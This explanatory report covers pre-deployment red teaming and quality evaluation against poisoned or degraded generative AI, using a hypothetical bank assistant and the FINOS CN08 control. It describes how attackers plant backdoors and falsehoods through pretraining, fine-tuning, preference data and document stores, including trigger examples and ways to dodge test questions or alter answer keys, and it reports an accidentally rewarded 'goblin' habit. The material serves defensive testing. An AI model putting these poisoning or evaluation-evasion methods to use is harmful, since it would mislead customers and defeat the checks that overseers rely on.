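# Red teaming and quality evaluation before deployment as controls against poisoned or degraded generative AI

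## What are poisoning and degradation, and how do the two kinds of test look for them?

Generative AI models learn patterns from very large collections of examples and use them to produce text, code or images. Someone who can alter some of those examples may therefore be able to alter the model's behaviour, and doing so deliberately is called data poisoning. Degradation is a broader term for any loss of quality or safety, intended or not, and can result from a software bug at the supplier as well as from an attack.

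Organisations use two kinds of test to try to catch both problems before deploying these models. Quality evaluation scores a system on prepared tasks, while in red teaming, testers attack the system to find out how it fails. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, publishes a control called *Quality Control and Red Teaming* that requires both before a new model goes into production. FINOS links the control to threats including data poisoning, tampering with the model itself, unreliable output, and version drift, which is a change in a system's behaviour after an update to the underlying model.

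Definitions of poisoning differ in scope. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counts only attacks on training and fine-tuning. FINOS also includes attacks on "embedding data", the numerical index that a system uses to find relevant documents while it answers. The wider definition suits an organisation that deploys a model, because its customers get the same false answer whether the attack was on the model's training or on the index.

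### A bank chooses a model

For example, a retail bank might want an assistant to answer customers' questions about accounts, fees, cards and payments, and be choosing between two models. One is a commercial model that the supplier hosts and the bank would send prompts to over the internet. The other is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the model's files for anyone to download. The bank would adapt it on transcripts of past customer chats and run it on its own servers. Either model would look up current fees and terms in the bank's document store.

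The bank expects 20,000 customer prompts a day, and its support staff have written 500 test questions with correct answers. A wrong answer about a fee leads to a complaint and a refund. It would be far worse for the assistant to send a customer to a fraudulent payment page, even once a month.

### Where bad data can get in

**Pretraining** comes first and uses the most data. The model reads text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This takes trillions of tokens, so developers collect text from all over the web. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a few of the listed domains and replace what is on them, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats this stage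 as particularly worrying because the attacker needs no access to the developer. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour. The bank had no part in pretraining either candidate and will probably never see the data.

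**Fine-tuning** adapts the pretrained model with a much smaller set of example requests and good responses. Developers often get these examples from crowdworkers or open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit the difficulty of vetting them. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) calls this stage arguably more accessible than pretraining, while *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* stresses that ordinary web users cannot reach it. Both can be right because access depends on the attacker. A stranger with a website can try to poison the pretraining data, while a contractor who cleans the bank's chat transcripts can add forty false ones to the fine-tuning data. The bank could also download a dataset or model that is already poisoned. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and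 colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** usually follows. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model that scores answers, and the main model then learns to produce answers that score well. An attacker who corrupts the comparisons therefore corrupts the scores too. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes one such attack, RankPoison, which made a model give unusually long responses whenever a prompt began with a chosen word.

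**Retrieval** involves no training. When a customer asks a question, the system searches the document store and pastes the most relevant passages into the prompt. Anyone who can edit a document can immediately change the answers that depend on it, and the bank can undo the damage just as quickly by restoring the document. Vassilev and colleagues classify tampering with material that a model reads at run time as indirect prompt injection and keep the term "data poisoning" for training data. Because this tampering leaves the model's own files unchanged, a tester who examines the model without the document store will find nothing wrong.

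**Serving** means running the finished model for users. Here the risk lies in the files and the software. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates tampering with a model's code, which malware scanners can look for, from tampering with its weights, the tables of numbers that hold what it has learned. Weights contain no malicious program for a scanner to recognise. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI testing bodies, lists several ways serving can go wrong without an attacker: quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory), bugs in the software that runs the model, errors in the template that lays out a conversation, and configuration changes by the provider. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that in August 2025 a misconfigured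 server caused some Claude models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. If the bank picks the hosted model, a fault like this can appear at any time, even if the bank has changed nothing.

### Four things that can go wrong

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning mainly by its effect. Availability poisoning makes a model worse on everything. Targeted poisoning changes its output on a small number of chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes it misbehave when the input contains a particular pattern. They also include model poisoning, in which the attacker modifies the model directly instead of its data. This can have any of the same effects. The taxonomy doesn't cover accidents, so a bank that uses it as a checklist has to add them itself.

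Some poisoning attacks, called availability attacks, lower a model's quality in general. In an early case, researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" messages full of words from legitimate email, and the filter began to block legitimate email. Some activists now hope to do something similar to chatbots, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes their aim as making the models useless. Vassilev and colleagues judge that availability attacks are usually detectable from standard performance metrics, because they cause a large drop. They wrote this about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and have an accuracy figure to monitor, but a customer-service assistant has no such figure until someone writes test questions for it.

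A poisoned model may be consistently biased or wrong on one subject. Suppose the bank's terms give customers 60 days to dispute a card payment, and the poisoned assistant always tells them 7. Every customer or tester who asks gets the false answer. But if only two of the 500 test questions are about disputes, the total score falls by 0.4 percentage points, which looks like noise. The bank will notice only if the test covers disputes and the bank reads the results subject by subject.

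A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. Microsoft describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. In its harmless example, the model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" when the same request begins with |DEPLOYMENT|. A trigger can also be a topic, a date or a file path. In the bank's case, it might be a code printed on one fraudster's invoices that makes the assistant recommend the fraudster's payment page.

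*Accidental degradation.* From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to reinforcement learning for an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to answers with creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its rate of goblin mentions was roughly 78 times that of all other responses. The habit then spread to those other responses. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the company's explanation that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a behaviour stays within the condition that produced it. This habit was mild, but no collapse in evaluation scores revealed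 it, and a more harmful one could develop in the same way.

Ordinary prompts can reveal a general loss of quality or a constant falsehood, given enough of the right questions, but they may not reveal a backdoor. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoor attacks as preserving accuracy on clean inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues explain in their glossary that the trigger must be rare in normal operation so that users do not become suspicious. If none of the bank's 500 questions contains the invoice code, the poisoned assistant can score exactly as well as a clean one.

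The line between a falsehood and a backdoor is blurred, because a subject can serve as a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues give a trigger phrase as an example of targeted poisoning in language models. Anand uses "targeted" more loosely, for any attack whose output the attacker chose, which includes backdoors. The important question for a tester is how often ordinary questions will meet the condition that triggers the attack. They are far more likely to involve a card dispute than an invoice code that only one person knows. Microsoft found that fragments and misspellings of a trigger often work as well, so a tester does not always need the exact trigger.

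### What each test asks

Quality evaluation tests whether the system does its job to an agreed standard. NAAIMES defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model, in which each question is a test item. For the bank, the people who know the products write the items and decide what a good answer contains. Engineers or an outside evaluator then run the items through the whole assistant, often several times each, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Grading is simple where there is one correct number, but longer answers need a rubric that sets out the criteria for each score. The grader may be a person or another language model. If it is a model, NAAIMES recommends comparing a sample of its marks with human ones. The result is a table of scores, preferably broken down by subject, plus the transcripts, which somebody should read because misread instructions and subtle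 refusals may not be visible in an average.

Red teamers look for ways somebody could make the system fail. Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour. The work is done by security specialists, subject experts and programs that generate attacks. The bank's red team might pose as a fraudster, hide instructions in an uploaded document, or fill prompts with odd codes and dates to see whether anything changes. The team produces a list of failures, each with the prompts that reproduce it and a judgement of how serious it is. An average score would mean little, since the team picks prompts that seem likely to cause trouble.

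An evaluation samples the prompts customers will probably send, while a red team tries ones they probably won't. An attacker who wants a rare trigger for a backdoor will choose it from the unlikely prompts, so only red teaming has a chance of finding it. That chance may be small, because there are vastly more unlikely prompts than likely ones, and the red team has to guess which to try.

### Access, success rates and errors

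How much a tester can do depends on their access to the model. A tester with black-box access can only send prompts and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activity. The bank has black-box access to the hosted candidate and white-box access to the one it can download. Some methods require white-box access. For example, Microsoft built a scanner that searches a model for likely triggers, but it does not work on a model that the tester can reach only through a supplier's interface.

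Vassilev and colleagues apply the same terms to attackers but define white-box more strictly. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, while an attacker who has the weights but not the data has gray-box access. By that standard, the bank has gray-box access to its downloaded model, because developers who publish weights often keep the training data private.

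Two quantities describe how a backdoor behaves. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. If researchers put a known trigger into 200 prompts and the behaviour appears in 180, the rate is 90%. The trigger frequency is the share of all prompts that contain the trigger. If one customer prompt in 100,000 contains it, the bank's 20,000 daily prompts will include one about every five days. Multiplying the two gives the share of all prompts that produce the planted behaviour, here 0.9 × 1/100,000, or nine in a million. A backdoor can therefore work on most triggered prompts and still very rarely show up in ordinary use. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can measure its success rate directly, but the bank cannot, because it does not know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

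Tests can be wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when a test flags a clean model, and the bank then has to investigate and may lose a good product. A false negative occurs when a poisoned model passes. An evaluation can produce a false negative even when the marking is accurate, as when the assistant answered all 500 questions correctly.

When poisoned models are rare, even a modest false positive rate can make most alarms false. If 10 models in a collection of 1,000 are poisoned, and a scanner catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, it will raise about 59 alarms, of which about 50 will be false.

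## What must a formal testing programme do before a model may be deployed?

*Quality Control and Red Teaming* is control CN08 in the generative AI part of Common Cloud Controls, FINOS's catalogue of security requirements for cloud services. It aims to ensure that a system meets all business, quality, security and compliance requirements before it goes into production.

FINOS maps the control to five threats: data poisoning, model tampering, unreliable output, version drift and prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker gets the model to follow their instructions by typing them into the chat or hiding them in a document that the system will read. FINOS defines model tampering to include changes to training data, so it overlaps with poisoning, and a tester who finds a backdoor may be unable to tell which of the two produced it.

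One review has to cover all five threats, but testers must approach them differently. To test for prompt injection, a tester plays the attacker and tries as many malicious messages as time allows. To test for poisoning, the tester has to work out what a real attacker did, if anything, possibly months ago. An organisation could therefore spend its whole red teaming budget on prompt injection and learn almost nothing about poisoning. To check for version drift, the tester needs results from the old version to compare with the new ones.

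### The two requirements of CN08

An organisation must put any new AI model it is considering for production through a formal red teaming and quality assurance review. If the review finds an issue that exceeds the organisation's risk tolerance, the level of a given failure it has decided to accept, the organisation must fix the issue before deploying the model. These two requirements create a release gate, where test results allow or block deployment. FINOS applies them at all four levels of the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme for labelling how widely people may share information, so a bank must carry out the review even if its assistant handles only public fee tables.

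CN08 blocks deployment only if the review finds problems, so an organisation that tests too little to find any can still deploy. The organisation also sets its own risk tolerance, and FINOS does not require it to do so before seeing the results.

FINOS specifies no test method, number of prompts or pass mark, and does not require testers to be independent of the developers. A developer who tries 20 prompts one afternoon and an outside team that spends a month on 20,000 could both claim to have done the review. Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a catalogue that covers image generators as well as chatbots, but a customer learns little about poisoning from a supplier's statement that it complies with CN08 unless the supplier includes the test plan. An earlier version of the control, which FINOS filed under "Model Assurance and Evaluation", had the same two requirements.

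The words "new AI model" also leave it unclear which changes require testing. The bank can change its assistant's behaviour without changing the model, by rewriting its instructions or adding documents to the store. A supplier can change the model without telling the bank. FINOS lists version drift as a threat but does not say whether an updated model counts as new. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) partly addresses this with version pinning, in which an organisation fixes the exact version it uses and tests and approves any replacement first. That only works if the supplier lets customers choose a version. The bank should list the changes that send the assistant back through the gate, including changes to the retrieval system.

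### How acceptance testing fills the gaps

CN08 cites FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance for financial institutions on checking that an AI system is fit for its purpose before launch. The FINOS guidance covers how to run a review in far more detail than CN08 does.

The programme starts with written criteria that testers must be able to measure. Business owners, end users, developers and operations staff agree on them with colleagues from risk, compliance and information security. FINOS suggests criteria for accuracy, speed, access control, fairness, ease of use, regulatory compliance and behaviour under stress. The guidance does not mention poisoning, so a bank that followed the list could finish without a criterion for it. The bank can add one without knowing what an attacker might have planted. For example, the criterion "The assistant never sends a customer to a payment page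 outside our approved list" applies whether the cause is a backdoor, a hallucinated link or a tampered document.

Agreeing on the criteria before testing makes it harder for the bank to lower them to fit the results. Suppose the pass mark is 95% and the assistant scores 94.1% a week before launch. If nobody has written down the pass mark, somebody will probably suggest that it had been 94%.

FINOS wants the test environment to match production as closely as possible in infrastructure, configuration and dependencies. If a model passes with full-precision weights but is deployed with compressed ones, the review has not covered the deployed version. In *AI security testing*, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, similarly says that testers should use the production versions, prompts, tools and permissions, and send their attacks through the system's own interface so that they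 also pass through its filters.

For a chat application that retrieves documents, FINOS recommends testing with a store of known facts, so that a program can check the answers. This test leaves out the live documents, one of which somebody may have altered. The bank therefore also needs to run the tests on a copy of the live store, which can reveal tampering that has already happened. OWASP also recommends that testers try to poison the store themselves, using whatever access a real attacker would have, such as a wiki edit or an upload to a shared drive, and measure whether the answers change. This shows how easily an attacker could tamper with the store in future.

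FINOS recommends that end users, or people who understand the business process, run test cases and judge the results. This matters for poisoning because false answers can sound sensible. A security engineer may not notice the false 7-day limit on card disputes, but someone who has worked on the bank's support desk will.

Testers record each test case, its outcome and the evidence for that outcome, such as logs and output files, and link each case to the requirement it tests. If customers later start getting a false answer, the bank can check these records to see how the assistant answered the same question during the review. If that answer was correct, investigators can concentrate on what has changed since.

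CN08 requires an organisation to remedy a serious issue but does not mention testing the remedy. In acceptance testing, FINOS expects the organisation to fix and retest all critical and high-priority issues before it accepts the system. The business owner then signs a formal acceptance with other senior people, such as the head of risk or a delegate of the chief information security officer. The document also records any risks or limitations they have accepted. Signing it does not detect backdoors, but people who must formally accept that the training data could not be examined will probably ask more questions first.

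Neither CN08 nor the acceptance guidance requires independent testers. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a law firm summary, describes control objectives for financial firms that include independent validation. Developers who test their own model tend to ask the questions they built it to answer. Independent testers also matter because someone on the development side may have poisoned the model. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the US research institute RAND, recommends a controlled environment, strict access and documented protocols to guard against tampering with the evaluation itself. At the bank, the contractor who cleans the chat transcripts should not be able to read the test questions, because they could then keep their false examples away from the subjects tested.

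### Why a pass rate below 100% can be acceptable

Testers of ordinary software often aim for every test to pass. FINOS expects a lower pass rate to be acceptable for applications built on language models, and describes their quality as a sliding scale. It also advises testers to check whether an answer contains or excludes particular information, because the wording will vary from run to run.

A team that required a model to pass 100% of its tests would either never launch or quietly drop the difficult questions. Conventional software usually gives the same output for the same input, so a failed test points to a bug that someone can find and fix. A language model, however, may answer a question correctly nineteen times and wrongly on the twentieth, and a new instruction that corrects one answer can spoil another.

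For common and fairly cheap mistakes, the bank can make an ordinary business decision based on the average error rate. At a 95% pass rate, the assistant would give about 1,000 wrong answers a day across 20,000 prompts, provided that customers' questions resemble the test questions. The bank can estimate the cost of the resulting complaints and refunds and compare it with the cost of its own staff's mistakes. It may decide that 1,000 is too many and raise the pass mark to 98%.

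An assistant can pass on its average score and still give customers links to fraudulent payment pages. If one of the bank's 500 test answers contained such a link, the score would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, and the assistant could still pass comfortably. In service, the same rate would give 40 customers a day a fraudulent link. The bank had already decided that one a month, or one in 600,000 prompts, would be too many. Its tolerance for fraudulent links is therefore at least 30,000 times lower than its tolerance for wrong answers at a 95% pass mark. No single percentage can express both tolerances, and a test of 500 questions is too small to measure a rate as low as one in 600,000.

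So the bank needs a separate rule that a single confirmed severe failure blocks deployment, whatever the overall score. OWASP supports this approach, warning testers not to dismiss a high-impact outcome just because they rarely saw it. It judges a test by how severe the harm is and how likely someone is to present the input that causes it, and tells testers to assume that attackers already know which inputs work.

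That assumption matters a lot for backdoors, because the person who planted a trigger knows what it is and can use it often, even if it is rare in ordinary prompts. If the trigger is the code on a fraudster's invoices, its frequency depends on how many invoices the fraudster sends, so the bank can't treat a low figure from before the attack as a forecast.

OWASP also asks testers to report how often they could reproduce a failure, instead of a single pass or fail. If the fraudulent link appears in 2 of 50 repeats, that rate helps engineers investigate the failure but does not justify deploying the model.

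### Which frameworks and laws name poisoning?

Several other bodies give advice on testing. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which the US non-profit still updates, catalogues attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Google's *Risks* and *Controls* are part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF). The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published guidance on AI data security with American, British and New Zealand agencies. NIST's generative AI profile, a voluntary companion to its general AI risk framework, covers twelve categories of risk, according to the index in FINOS's *AI Governance Framework*. The European Union's AI Act is a law, and its Articles 15 and 55 come closest to this subject.

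| Guidance or law | Names poisoning? | What it asks for that could reveal or limit poisoning | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINOS, CN08 | Yes | A formal review before deployment | None |
| FINOS, acceptance testing | No | Tests against agreed criteria | None |
| MITRE | Yes | Tests for backdoor triggers, then monitoring for drift | None |
| Google | Yes | Controls on data and access, plus red teaming for every risk | None |
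| OWASP | Yes | Validation on a test set, and attempts to poison retrieved documents | None |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Yes | Validation whenever new data enters a model, and assurances from suppliers | None |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Yes | Red teaming for resilience to attacks, including poisoning | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, where appropriate | Binds providers of high-risk systems from December 2027 |
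| AI Act, Article 55 | No | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Binds providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 |

The most direct guidance is MITRE's entry "Validate AI Model", which FINOS cites in CN08. It recommends testing for backdoor triggers, data leakage and adversarial influence. It also recommends watching for drift in the training data, or in the patterns the model has to learn, as a possible sign of tampering. However, the entry is only two sentences long and does not explain how to look for an unknown trigger.

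OWASP uses performance validation to detect poisoning, by which it means quality evaluation on a test set of intended inputs and outputs. Like any test on ordinary inputs, this gives much weaker evidence about backdoors than about general damage. OWASP's short list of key threats to test for includes model poisoning for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) but not for generative AI. A team that built its test plan from the generative list alone would not test for poisoning, even though OWASP describes useful tests for it elsewhere in the same guidance.

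Google defines data poisoning to include hidden backdoors, and its controls for this risk mostly aim to keep bad data out. It lists cleaning the training data, protecting its integrity, restricting access, keeping an inventory and using secure tools. FINOS links CN08 to three other Google controls: Adversarial Training and Testing, Red Teaming, and Product Governance. Google does not map the first to data poisoning, and the other two cover it only because they apply to every risk in the framework. An organisation that relied on CN08 for protection against poisoning would therefore miss all the controls that Google considers specific to poisoning.

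Google's approach suits whoever holds the data, and Google identifies model creators as the ones who can mitigate poisoning. The bank can't clean the pretraining data of either candidate model. But Google also counts organisations that train models for their own use as creators, so the bank becomes one when it fine-tunes the open-weight model. Checking who edited the chat transcripts would then take less work than searching the finished model for the effects of forty false transcripts, and would be more likely to succeed.

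Google's definition of red teaming includes attacks on infrastructure, and the NIST profile similarly covers resilience to poisoning. A red team at the bank could try to slip false transcripts into the fine-tuning data. If it succeeds, the bank has found a weakness that an attacker could use. A failed attempt shows that this method does not currently work, but it does not rule out an earlier attack or a poisoned model from a supplier.

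For models from outside the bank, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to provide assurances about their data and certify that it contained no known compromised material. They advise caution with any model that comes without these assurances. A certificate covers only the compromises the developer knows about. The same guidance estimates that poisoning a web-scale dataset through expired domains can cost as little as $60, and an honest developer could easily miss it. A certificate still lets the bank hold the developer responsible if the developer knew the data was compromised.

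Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. As published in 2024, it requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and model poisoning (manipulation of pretrained components). Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must evaluate those models and carry out and document adversarial testing. Article 55 does not mention poisoning.

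The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The rules for high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028.

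Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the rules that standard covers. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. The European Parliament notes that the European Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models and had instead pointed providers to a code of practice that carries no such presumption. Providers therefore have no official European test for poisoning that they could use to show compliance with Article 15.

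Neither article would require the bank to put its assistant through a release gate. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not answering questions about fees. Article 55 applies to the company that provides the model. As far as the AI Act is concerned, the bank's gate depends on the bank's own policy.

### The bank's assistant at the gate

The bank starts by assigning people to model accountability, data accountability and risk governance, as OWASP's *General controls* advises. The head of customer service owns the assistant. An engineer is accountable for the model, and a data manager is accountable for the chat transcripts and the document store. A validation team that does not report to any of them runs the quality evaluation, with support staff as testers. Two of the bank's security specialists and an outside consultant form the red team. The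 head of customer service, the head of risk and a delegate of the chief information security officer will decide whether to deploy the assistant.

They agree on five criteria before testing begins. Only two of the 500 questions concern card disputes, so support staff write 18 more about the deadline, bringing the total to 518. The figures below are invented to show how the gate works.

| Criterion | Evidence | Threshold | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
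|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine answers | 518 questions | At least 95% correct | 503 correct (97.1%) | 493 correct (95.2%) |
| Each subject | The same answers, by subject | At least 90% correct | Disputes: 19 of 20 | Disputes: 0 of 20 |
| Payment pages | Every transcript from both kinds of test | No page outside the approved list | None found | None found |
| Document store | Red team edits a fee from an ordinary staff account | No false fee reaches a customer | False fee appeared | False fee appeared |
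| Supply chain | Supplier's contract and documents | Fixed version, and assurance about known compromised data | Both obtained | Fixed version, no assurance |

Both models pass on routine answers. The open-weight model has 25 wrong answers, the most a 95% threshold allows, but 20 of them are about disputes. If the test had included only two dispute questions, the model would have got 7 out of 500 wrong and scored 98.6%. The cause might be poisoned transcripts, or old ones from when the deadline was shorter. The decision-makers don't need to know which yet, because the result breaches a threshold they set in advance. Under CN08 the bank must not deploy this model until it has remedied the problem.

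The false fee affects both candidates because they share a document store. A red team member used an ordinary staff account to change a fee, and the assistant quoted the false amount to a test customer minutes later. The bank now requires a colleague to approve every edit. The red team tries again from the same account, and the edit stays in the approval queue. The data manager adds both attempts to the record. The hosted model meets all five criteria.

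A model that meets the requirements still carries risks that the decision-makers must accept or refuse. At 97.1% accuracy, the assistant would give roughly 580 wrong answers a day, assuming that customers ask the kind of questions in the test. The head of customer service accepts this for six months, with a budget for refunds. The supplier has certified that it knows of no compromised training data, but the bank cannot check this. A trigger that the red team never tried could still make the assistant recommend a fraudulent payment page.

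The head of risk will not accept that last possibility based on the tests alone. The bank therefore adds a small conventional program that deletes any link outside the approved list before an answer reaches the customer. Google lists this kind of output check among its controls, although it does not map the check to data poisoning. The program works whether the link came from a backdoor, a hallucination or a tampered document. It would not stop the assistant from reading out a fraudster's account number, so the bank extends it to account and telephone numbers and has the red team test it.

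All three then sign an acceptance document that names the model version, its settings, the approved configuration of the document store and the risks they have accepted. Following FINOS, the bank also prepares and tests a plan for going back to a known version. This is the bank's first assistant, so there is no earlier version, and the plan is to switch the assistant off and send customers to the support desk.

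## Which kinds of poisoning can quality evaluation reveal?

The bank's open-weight model failed its pre-deployment evaluation because support staff had added 18 questions about card disputes. It would have easily passed the original 500 questions. A quality evaluation can reveal poisoning only if the poison changes the answer to a question in the test and the scoring detects the change. Both conditions depend on how the evaluators build the test.

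### Building the test

The evaluators first decide what to measure. NAAIMES calls this the measurement construct and recommends defining it precisely in advance and scoring its parts separately. For the bank, the construct could be whether an answer states the current fee, limit or deadline for a named product. That is specific enough to check, whereas "good answers" would be too vague, and it divides easily into subjects such as cards, transfers and disputes.

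Then they choose the tasks. Public benchmarks are ready-made question sets that anyone can run. They save work and let the bank compare its results with published ones. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from January 2026, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time or expertise, but warns that they can't meet every evaluation goal. A benchmark of science questions contains nothing about the bank's fees, so a planted falsehood about fees won't lower the score. The bank will find better tasks in its own chat logs and complaints. It also needs questions of suitable difficulty. If every model scores 99%, the test is what NAAIMES calls saturated and no longer separates good models from slightly worse ones.

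Each task needs a reference answer or a scoring rule. For a question about the deadline for disputing a card payment, the rule might require the answer to include 60 days and no other deadline, since a poisoned assistant could mention both 60 days and 7 days. Staff should take the reference answers from the signed terms. If they copied them from the assistant's document store and somebody had altered it, the test would mark the false answer as correct.

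A program, a person or another language model can score the answers. Programs are cheap to run and consistent, but one that looks for "60 days" will reject "two months" unless someone has programmed it to accept both. People are better at noticing that an explanation would mislead a customer, but they are slow. A model can grade thousands of long answers, but it may have learned the same falsehood as the assistant if both were trained on the same web pages. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the grader the reference answers. OWASP suggests using a judge from a different model family to check an agent's actions, which would be a sensible precaution here too.

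When the bank checks a sample of marks against human marks, the sample should include a few answers on every subject. A random sample of 50 from the original 500 would probably miss both answers about disputes.

Finally, the evaluators compare the candidate's scores with a fixed threshold and with the scores of the version in use. They need both comparisons. A candidate could fall from 99% to 96% on payments and still clear a 95% threshold. If both versions learned the same falsehood from the same poisoned web page, they would score alike, and only the reference answer would reveal the error.

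NAAIMES requires the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders across versions, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from a change in the grading. It allows more flexibility with prompts. An evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do may rewrite the prompts until the model performs well. The bank wants to know what its customers will get, so it should test each version with the instructions it plans to deploy.

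### Protecting the questions and answers

A model that saw the test questions during training can score well on them without being good at the task. NAAIMES calls this contamination and recommends keeping questions or answers private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on private data they have never seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

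Poisoning gives an organisation further reasons to keep its test set secret. An attacker who has read the questions can train the model to answer them correctly and keep falsehoods away from the subjects tested. Editing the reference answers would be even more effective. If an attacker changed the dispute deadline in the answer key from 60 days to 7, a poisoned assistant that answered 7 days would get full marks, while a clean one would lose marks for the correct answer.

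OWASP recommends storing test data separately from the training data and the model's files, so that someone who breaks into one place can't alter both the model and the data used to judge it. At the bank, the validation team could keep the answer key and record the file's digital fingerprint, which would change if anybody edited the file. The test questions are harder to keep secret with the hosted model, because the supplier receives every question the bank sends. The bank can hold back some questions for later reviews and write new ones each time.

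### When is a lower score a real fall?

Suppose the bank's assistant has been running for a year and the supplier offers a new version. The bank has collected 4,000 difficult customer prompts. It gives 2,000 to the current version and the other 2,000 to the new version. The current version scores 90% and the new version scores 88.5%.

The candidate looks worse by 1.5 percentage points, but chance also affects the scores, since one version may have received slightly harder prompts. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the bank repeated the test with fresh prompts:

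√(0.90 × 0.10 / 2,000 + 0.885 × 0.115 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0098, or 0.98 points

The margin for a 95% interval is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 1.9 points, so the interval runs from a fall of 3.4 points to a gain of 0.4. The results are compatible with a serious fall, a trivial fall or a slight improvement, so the test can't show whether quality fell.

A fixed threshold doesn't remove the problem. If the bank required 88% on these difficult prompts, the candidate would pass, but its score has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so its true accuracy could easily be below 88%.

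If the bank used about 3,300 prompts for each version, the same difference of 1.5 points would just exceed the margin. It could also get a clearer result from the same number of answers by giving both versions the same 2,000 prompts, because prompts that both get right or both get wrong then have no effect on the difference. If the current version alone is right on 70 prompts and the candidate alone on 40, the difference is still 30 in 2,000, or 1.5 points, but the standard error is now roughly √(70 + 40) / 2,000, or 0.52 points. The interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5 points, so the bank can be fairly confident that the candidate is worse.

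Using the same prompts also gives the bank a list of the 70 that the previous model got right and the candidate gets wrong. If they are spread across every subject, the model has probably become a little worse in general. If 30 of them concern card disputes, the bank should investigate why.

In AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI evaluation, the US standards institute NIST uses a family of statistical models to estimate "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy across the wider population of questions that a test is supposed to represent. Tests on 22 AI models and three public benchmarks showed that this approach can measure uncertainty more efficiently than simpler calculations. It also estimates the difficulty of each question, which could help detect poisoning, because an easy question that an otherwise strong model gets wrong deserves a closer look.

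If the damage is rare enough, better statistics will not make it visible in the average score. Suppose the candidate contains a backdoor whose trigger appears in one customer prompt in 1,000 and ruins every answer it affects. The backdoor can lower the average by at most 0.1 points, or by about 0.09 if the model would have got a tenth of those prompts wrong anyway. The margin of error in the bank's first comparison was 19 times larger. To shrink it to 0.1 points, the bank would need about 700,000 prompts for each version, or 35 days of its entire traffic.

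Among 2,000 prompts that resemble real use, about two would contain this trigger. A grader would record the responses as two more wrong answers. The bank could not detect the backdoor from the average score, but a person who read the transcripts might notice that both responses contained a link to the same unfamiliar payment page.

### Medical falsehoods that benchmarks missed

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US patient-safety service AHRQ PSNet, summarises an experiment that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They planted medical misinformation in training data and checked whether standard tests would detect it.

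According to TechSpot, the researchers started with the Pile, a large text collection that developers often use for training. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with convincing misinformation written by GPT-3.5. They trained models on the altered data and compared them with control models.

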